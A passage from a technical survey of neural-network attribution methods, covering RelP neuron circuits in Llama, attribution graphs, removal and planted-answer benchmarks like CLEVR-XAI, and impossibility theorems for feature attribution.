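A paired baseline, such as the second prompt above, isn't always available, because someone has to write a matching sentence that changes only the feature of interest. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested RelP with a baseline of zero, which multiplies ρ by the neuron's activation instead of by the difference between its activations on the two prompts.

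The two versions can rank neurons very differently. With a coefficient of 0.4, a neuron whose activation is 5 on both prompts scores 2 under the zero baseline and 0 under the paired baseline. With the same coefficient, a neuron whose activation rises from 0 to 2 when the subject becomes plural scores 0.8 on the plural prompt under both. The paired baseline leaves out whatever the prompts have in common, so it is better suited to finding the neurons that handle grammatical number. The zero baseline also includes neurons that support the prediction in the same way on both prompts.

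With the zero baseline, MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than other types of units in the model itself, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. The method didn't need the alternative sentence, but it still needed the alternative answer because the metric was the difference between the two verbs' logits.

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP's scores are complete, meaning they add up to the output, if the rules freeze the nonlinearities and halve the gradient through the gated units. The proof covers only the zero baseline. With a paired baseline, the coefficients still come from one run, and the discrepancy in the normaliser example can occur.

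### Why an earlier study needed 1,500 neurons

An earlier result had suggested that neurons were a poor unit for circuits. Samuel Marks and others studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. About 100 of these features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain even half of it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with RelP.

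The studies differ in several ways, and the unit is probably the most important. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work used MLP outputs as its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller with the same scoring method. The scoring method can explain less of the gap. RelP improved the faithfulness of the neuron circuits in Pythia-70M too, but they remained much larger than the feature circuits.

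The architecture may also have contributed. Llama's MLPs have gated units, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets a model represent more features while keeping few neurons active. Testing MLP activations in Pythia-70M would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

The count of 100 features also leaves out some of what those circuits used. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and the circuits could include the reconstruction errors as extra components. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed. Neurons have no such errors because they are part of the model itself.

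### Attribution graphs and frozen nonlinearities

A list of important neurons doesn't show how they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, draws these connections as an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, internal features and possible outputs, and each connection has a score.

Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with features that are rarely active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder changes the model's behaviour. In an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts where the original model predicted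 the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, adding the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as constants and freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Its activations and logits then match the original model's exactly.

Freezing also makes the direct paths between any two features linear. If feature s has activation a_s and the total weight of all direct paths from s to feature t is w, the connection has a score of a_s · w. A backward pass that stops at every nonlinearity computes w. Suppose two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3 and path weights to t of 1.5 and −0.5. Their connections score 3 and −1.5, and if t has no other inputs, its total before the nonlinearity is 1.5. The scores divide this total exactly, as in the linear model from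 the first section.

The match in activations holds only for that exact prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement model could produce the same numbers by a different mechanism, so they change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They report that the effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

As in CP-LRP, freezing the attention weights means that the method does not explain why a head attended to a particular position. For example, one prompt contains the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, "(N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

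### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, and Ameisen and colleagues mention MLP neurons as an alternative unit. Arora and colleagues tried MLP neurons on a question that Anthropic had already studied with transcoders in another model: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? To answer it, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

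They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 such questions, using a zero baseline. For the Dallas question, they kept 257 neurons with high scores. From these they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups. For example, one group responded to Texas and another promoted words for capitals.

To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and ran the model again. This changed the model's first choice of answer for five of the six groups, all except the group for the concept of a state. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Across the whole dataset, steering a single neuron from the group that promotes capitals changed the first choice from the capital to the state in most questions.

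These experiments are good evidence that the neurons take part in the reasoning step, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. They are weaker evidence that the six groups describe the whole computation. The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose a different factor for each group, and the remaining 234 neurons may contribute much of the computation.

They also removed 12 neurons by hand from all circuits because these were active on every dataset and at many token positions. Such neurons can easily get high scores with a zero baseline. A paired baseline might have made it unnecessary to remove those whose activations hardly changed between the prompts.

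Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement again to study the connections between neurons. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them. About 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of over 80% when the backward pass stopped at the MLPs between the connected neurons and so counted only direct effects. Letting the pass continue through those MLPs worked less well, perhaps because a connection's score then includes effects that other connections already cover.

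### Newer methods and benchmark scores

RelP's advantage is less clear for larger units. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues report results for Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs. They measure the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes. The best version of RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as attribution patching applied to connections. Arora and colleagues overstate this result in the main text, where they call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark.

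*Matryoshka attribution* learns the scores by training instead of computing them from one backward pass. Each step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards their activations from the second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to minimize the change in the output. After one step, the scores are equivalent on average to a form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects them based on how replacing the activations affects the output.

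On the benchmark's hidden test set, this method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A circuit that always matched the full model would score about 1, so 5.6 means the selected circuits exaggerate the behaviour several times over. The paper acknowledges this flaw and adds a measure of how small a circuit can be while still preferring the right answer. On that measure, integrated gradients does about as well or slightly better for some units. In the paper's comparison of rankings, the weaker gradient methods differed from the stronger ones on MLPs but not on attention heads, which fits the pattern in the RelP test.

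*Layer-wise Target Propagation* takes the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and passes it backwards through a linearised copy of the network. It requires no training or second prompt. By default, it gives half the weight to paths that carry content, such as attention values, and half to paths that control the flow, such as queries, keys and gates. On long passages from a question-answering dataset, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

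The paper tests component scores by removing and restoring attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On factual statements, its method's total score was 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching. On indirect objects, the gap was small (86.9 against 84.4), and ranking attention heads by activation size alone scored 92.9. The comparison doesn't include RelP. When checked directly on 1,024 attention heads, the method's scores correlated at 0.80 with activation patching. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary.

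### Do the same neurons recur?

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, mostly the same components should matter across prompts, and removing them should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They took the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's top units that belonged to the circuit. For specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

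| Units and scoring method | Median share of units that recur | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred.

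Removing the few neurons that did recur did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them, so they did not solve the consistency problem.

These findings limit what the 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement can show, but they do not contradict it. Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over sentences with the same pattern and subject position, which favours neurons that recur. Li and Subramani's top 10% also amounts to at least 22,900 neurons per prompt, many of which may have little effect, although recurrence remained low for smaller circuits. It is still unknown whether a few hundred neurons would be enough for freely written sentences.

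Different scoring methods can also find largely different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model. For the same task, the circuits found by RelP and integrated gradients had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for heads and MLPs. The circuits of heads and MLPs that integrated gradients found for two different tasks were more similar, at 0.56.

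## Testing scores by removal, planted answers and proof

RelP and integrated gradients often chose different neurons for the same behaviour, and methods that score input features also disagree. Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have no list of true scores for a trained network that could settle such disagreements, so they rely on indirect evidence. They delete high-scoring features and see how the output changes, build data in which they know which features matter, or prove what a type of score can reveal.

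### Removal curves

A removal test deletes features one at a time in order of score and runs the network after each deletion. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring features are deleted first (the most-relevant-first curve) and stay high for as long as possible when the lowest-scoring features are deleted first (the least-relevant-first curve). Many of the removal results in earlier sections are the height of one of these curves or the gap between them.

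For example, suppose y = 5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3, all three inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0.

| Ranking, highest score first | Most relevant first | Average | Least relevant first | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 9, 8, 5, 0 | 5.5 | 2 |
| x_2, x_1, x_3 | 9, 6, 1, 0 | 4 | 9, 8, 3, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| x_3, x_2, x_1 | 9, 8, 5, 0 | 5.5 | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 3.5 | −2 |

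The correct ranking has the largest gap. Random rankings average 4.5 on both curves, so their average gap is zero.

The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same curves as scores of 100, 2 and 1. Sensitivity-n, a stricter measure from Ancona and colleagues, also tests the sizes of the scores. It compares the sum of the scores for each set of n features with the change in output when the whole set is removed. For x_1 and x_2 above, both numbers should be 8. As the first section explained, no scores can pass this test for every set once features interact.

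### Redundant features and unnatural inputs

When inputs are redundant, the two curves can favour different rankings. Suppose the output is 6 · max(x_1, x_2) + 2x_3 and all inputs are again 1, so either x_1 or x_2 alone can supply the 6.

| Ranking, highest score first | Most relevant first | Average | Least relevant first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 4.5 | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 5 |
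| x_1, x_3, x_2 | 8, 8, 6, 0 | 5.5 | 8, 8, 6, 0 | 5.5 |
| x_3, x_1, x_2 | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 5 | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 4.5 |

The most-relevant-first curve is lowest for the ranking that puts both x_1 and x_2 above x_3, because the output drops substantially only when both are deleted. The least-relevant-first curve is highest for the ranking that puts x_1 first and x_2 last, because deleting x_2 does not change the output and x_1 then preserves the 6 until the final step. A method that credits both redundant features can therefore do better than a method that credits only one on the most-relevant-first curve, and worse on the least-relevant-first curve.

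Leave-one-out gives scores of 0, 0 and 2, so it ranks x_3 first and has the worst gap in the table. This may partly explain why it did badly on the removal curves for BERT on long reviews.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose that in the first example x_3 always lies between 0.5 and 1 in the training data. Training doesn't constrain the network's output at x_3 = 0, which might be 6 lower than the formula gives. Deleting x_3 then lowers the output by 7, more than deleting x_1 does. A method would score higher on the test for ranking x_3 first, although x_3 can change the output by at most 0.5 within its normal range.

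This problem is hard to avoid, because every replacement value creates some unnatural inputs. The value also favours methods whose baseline matches it, as the tests with blurred photographs showed. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, suggest including a random order and a brute-force search for the order that changes the output most as comparisons. The search shows how much of a poor result is due to the test itself, but it is slow for large inputs.

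Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and others found that several popular removal-based measures correlated only weakly with one another, and that the best method on one measure was often the worst on another.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and others proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with unnatural inputs. It removes the highest-scoring features from every example in the dataset, for instance replacing pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered data and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removals. Because the new network has seen the replacement values in training, a drop in accuracy is more likely to come from the loss of useful information. A companion test keeps only the highest-scoring features and checks whether a new network can still learn the task.

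With retraining, the test measures whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, not whether the original network used the deleted features. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are always equal and the original network uses only x_1. A correct method gives all the credit to x_1. After the researcher deletes x_1 everywhere, the retrained network uses x_2 and is just as accurate, so the correct scores look no better than random ones.

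The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. If a method correctly gives high scores to the white strokes of a handwritten digit, replacing them with average grey leaves a grey digit on a black background, which a new network could learn to read.

Arras and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did about as well as random scores or worse. This is a reason not to use these methods' scores to choose which features to drop from a dataset, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they explain a particular network's prediction. The test also takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of deletion means training 50 new networks.

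### CLEVR-XAI

A planted-answer test avoids deletion and retraining by using data in which the researcher knows what the network should rely on. CLEVR-XAI, for example, consists of questions about 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing 3 to 10 simple objects of varying colour, material, size and shape on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevant pixels are those of that sphere.

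The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting or comparing several objects. Arras and colleagues trained a network on the original CLEVR dataset, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They tested explanations only for correct answers.

They used two measures, mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, counting as many pixels as the object covers. If the object covers 300 pixels, the measure uses the 300 highest-scoring pixels.

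| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Positive-only LRP in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP beat integrated gradients on both measures. Its lead was similar on complex questions. With relevant objects defined most narrowly, its mass accuracy on those questions was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients. The study did not include DeepLIFT, but Zhou and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and integrated gradients against known binding sites in the genomics audit described earlier.

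The CLEVR-XAI ranking compares the best version of each method, chosen using the correct answers. The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the z^B-rule for pixels. LRP with the ε-rule in every layer did very poorly. For integrated gradients, the best baseline was the average colour of the training images, and a black baseline reduced both accuracies to 0.27. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no correct answers to guide these choices. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors, although the tuning gave every method the same advantage.

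The plain background probably helps integrated gradients. Its baseline is the average colour, a grey close to that of the background, so background pixels score almost zero whatever the network does. Integrated gradients put 97% of its relevance on objects of some kind, slightly more than LRP did, but it put less on the right object than LRP did.

The measures also ignore signs, because Arras and colleagues first turned each pixel's scores for the three colour channels into one non-negative number, for example by summing their squares. A method could therefore do well without distinguishing evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

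### Good object maps and insensitivity to the class

The success of positive-only rules seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that the scores from such rules stop depending on the class. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may become serious only in networks with many more than the 12 layers they used. But Sixt and colleagues found strong convergence in a network with only six layers, so depth is probably not the full explanation.

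Another possible explanation is the design of the benchmark. A new question changes the activations in the upper part of the network, and therefore how LRP divides relevance. The heatmap can then move to another object even if the rule hardly responds to which output the user selects. The benchmark doesn't test that response, because it explains only the answer the network gave. A test would need to explain two answers, such as "metal" and "rubber", to the same question about the same picture.

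The ranking also conflicts with the results of the weight-randomisation test, which GradCAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues distrust that test because it alters the network. But the two tests measure different things, since a method can find the right object and still respond too little to the weights that turn visual features into an answer.

### When the network doesn't use the planted feature

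A network may reach the right answer without the planted feature, as with the simulated DNA in the DeepLIFT tests. In CLEVR-XAI, an object's shadow can reveal its shape. If the network uses the shadow, a heatmap that highlights the shadow would be correct, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

Arras and colleagues tested whether shadows and other context explain the shortfall by using only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The mass accuracy of LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.87 and that of integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70, so context explains little of the shortfall.

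The network's uncertainty may also explain some of the low scores. LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels it was 0.91, while the plain gradient improved from 0.49 to 0.82. A network that is uncertain which object the question refers to may use several, in which case spreading the relevance among them would be accurate.

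According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and others developed a protocol for text classifiers in which they insert an artificial clue into the training texts, check that the trained network uses it, and only then test whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. For example, one could add a nonsense word to every positive review. The network might ignore it because words like "wonderful" already show that the review is positive. To find out whether the network learned the clue, one could add the word to negative reviews and see whether the predictions flip.

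A network that generally uses a clue may not need it for every text. Setting the weights by hand, as Hao did for small LSTMs, gives more certainty about how the network works, but such networks are far simpler than trained ones.

### An impossibility theorem

A proof can cover a whole class of methods, beyond the particular networks and datasets tested in experiments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) studies whether scores show how a model behaves when one feature changes near its current value. Its theorem applies to methods that meet two conditions.

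- Completeness, with either a single baseline or the average output over several baselines.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least some baseline values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

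The proof works because completeness makes the score depend on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. For example, a model with one feature might have an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, while the user wants to know what happens between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
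| Falling | −2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Flat | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Straight lines connect the points. All three models get a score of 1 − (−2) = 3, so the score does not distinguish them. Changing the output at 0 from −2 to 4 would give all three a score of −3 without affecting their behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because adding separate functions of the other features does not change this feature's score.

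A test that uses the score to decide whether a model is rising or falling has a lowest probability of being correct over all rising models, and another over all falling models. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also achieves a sum of 1, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "rising", with 1 and 0.

Raising a feature with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and changing a feature with a score of zero may still change it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival risk.

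The theorem shows what an attribution method's scores cannot guarantee if the method meets both conditions, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is a different claim.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a related limit, proved by Fokkema and others, on using scores as advice about how to change a decision. If the output is |x|, raising it means increasing x when x is positive and decreasing x when x is negative. The correct advice flips at zero, but a score that changes continuously has to pass through values that give no clear advice.

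### From the worst case to typical models

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered averages over models. In one example, the model is f(x) = ax^n − x, the input is 1, and the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that a complete score and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases.

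Take n = 2, with baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 that count equally. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, and the score is 0.36a − 1. If a = 1, the slope is 1 and the score is −0.64. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in about 31% of draws. (The proof requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition that the paper leaves out of its statement. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs would differ in only about 2% of draws.)

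They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables of numbers and three with images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the scores predicted which direction of change was better, and whether the output depended strongly on the feature.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, possibly because the networks were more complicated. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they don't show whether scoring larger regions would help.

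These tasks test sensitivity, which the first section distinguished from attribution. A score of 3 in the table above correctly describes the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the output at 1.1. The experiments therefore show the risk of using integrated gradients scores to decide what to change, not that the method is bad at dividing up a difference from a baseline.

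### Which neuron-contribution methods the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the two conditions only for integrated gradients and SHAP. The three one-feature models show how the argument applies to other methods.

| Method | Rising | Falling | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP with exact conservation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×input, or basic LRP with the bias in the denominator | 1 | −1 | 0 |

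DeepLIFT is complete in ordinary ReLU networks, but it doesn't always meet the linearity condition. The functions f and g from the section on integrated gradients are equal, so adding f to the model x_1 + x_2 and subtracting g doesn't change its output. But at (3, 1), the Rescale scores change from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.5. The theorem's conclusion still applies to DeepLIFT, because the models in the proof can be built from a separate subnetwork for each feature, and summation-to-delta then forces the same scores.

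The argument doesn't apply to every architecture. Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies activations, as LSTMs do. This loss doesn't make the scores better at predicting the effect of a change.

Sarpong and Commey also list LRP as complete and linear, but its scores are meant to add up to f(x) rather than to a difference from a baseline, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. A version of LRP that conserves relevance exactly has the same weakness in this example, because it must assign the whole output of 1 to the only feature.

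Gradient×input and the equivalent form of LRP do distinguish the three models, because they use the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects dependence on a feature if the change in that feature is small enough. It can fail for larger changes, as it did on the saturating network.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. For example, to find out whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can vary the watermark and record the output.

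They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, the feature can vary over a range of 0.05, and the user wants to detect any change in output of at least 0.01. A bump of that height inside the range must be at least 0.02 wide, so a random value has at least a 40% chance of landing on it. Five random values give a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of detecting it. A change at the edge of the range can be half as wide, so a 90% chance of detecting it takes 11 values. The test has no false positives, because a single observed change proves that the output depends on the feature.

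The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which is often unknown for a large network. More efficient search methods exist, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established which tasks those methods are guaranteed to work on.
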